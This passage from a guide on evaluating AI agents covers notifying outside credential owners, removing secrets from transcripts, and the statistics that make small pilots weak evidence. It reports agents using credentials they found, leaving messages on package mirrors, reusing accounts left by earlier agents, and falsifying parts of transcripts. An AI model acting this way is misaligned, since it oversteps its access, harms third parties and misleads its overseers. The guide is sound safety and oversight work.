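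Jonas can't empty the coding evaluation's mirror after every run, because other teams depend on it. A separate mirror for evaluations would solve this, ideally with a fresh cache for each run. Read-only tokens may not be enough, because METR found that agents could leave messages on OpenAI's mirror with only the permissions needed to install packages.

### Telling outside owners

If an agent finds a credential that belongs to someone outside the organisation, the team should tell the owner even if the agent never used it, because other people could find it too. Owners may not discover the problem themselves. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company identified the incidents on 24 July and notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. By publication, it had reached two of them, and neither had detected the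 activity, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

Like an inventory record, the notice should identify the credential without revealing the secret. It should include where the agent found the credential, when the agent used it and what the agent did. If the team can't identify the owner, it should contact the company that issued the credential, which may be able to revoke it and warn the customer. AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users its agents had interacted with. Anthropic notified each government agency involved in the cases it reported in October.

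### Secrets in transcripts

Stored transcripts need their own inventory entry, because anyone with access to them can read every password that an agent displayed.

At three commands a minute, the 200 runs produce 216,000 commands and their output, too much for anyone to read. The team should search this text for exact copies of the credentials it issued, which produces almost no false alarms. It should also run a secret scanner to look for credentials that the agents found elsewhere, though the scanner will miss some, including any that an agent encoded or split across several lines.

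The team should revoke each working secret it finds before removing it from the transcript, because other copies may exist. It can then replace the secret with its inventory identifier, so investigators can still see which credential the agent used. The team should search for secrets again before sharing transcripts outside the team. For example, METR analysed about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, and Anthropic published the transcript from the PyPI incident.

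A transcript may also be wrong about what happened. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI found no such changes in the logs that its graders and monitors read, so the two organisations may have been describing different records. Investigators should compare the transcript with logs from the services the agent used.

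### Why a pilot is not enough

Tom might suggest running a pilot and dropping some of these checks if nothing goes wrong. If each run independently has a probability p of causing a problem, the chance of seeing at least one problem in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Based on the published figures, p is 6 in 141,006 (about 4.3 per 100,000) for Anthropic and 10 in 122 (8.2 percent) for AISI.

| Pilot runs | Chance of seeing a problem at Anthropic's rate | Chance of seeing a problem at AISI's rate |
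|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.15% | 95% |
| 200 | 0.85% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 4.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 70,400 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A few dozen runs would probably have revealed the problem at AISI, but at Anthropic's rate, a pilot of 1,000 runs would find no affected runs about 96 percent of the time. If a pilot of 200 runs finds none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which would mean an average of three affected runs in the next 200.

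The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of a problem. At AISI, problems affected 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 percent), 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 percent) and none of the 44 with the other five models. A clean pilot with one model may therefore be very weak evidence about another.

It also assumes that runs are independent, but four of Anthropic's six affected runs were attempts at the same challenge. If we count those four as one event, the chance of seeing a problem in 1,000 runs falls from 4.2 to 2.1 percent. At AISI, agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. At OpenAI, more than 50 agents found the main message board within a few hours of its first message. A small pilot could easily miss this kind of spread, which depends on many agents running at the same time.

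Reviewers also have to notice the problem. If they recognise only half of the affected runs, the chance of catching at least one in 1,000 runs again falls to 2.1 percent. Anthropic's first review missed an affected run, but adding it to the original six would not improve the estimate, because it was not among the 141,006 runs.

The pilot has to use the same tasks, time limits and network settings as the full evaluation. Both published rates come from cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards. If the rate in the coding evaluation is lower, a pilot is even less likely to reveal a problem.

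Pilots are much better at finding faults that affect every run, such as a broken tool or an open network connection, than rare ones. Only a tiny fraction of the runs that Anthropic reviewed harmed anyone, but one connection test from an idle sandbox in each affected environment could have found the open internet access before any agent started.
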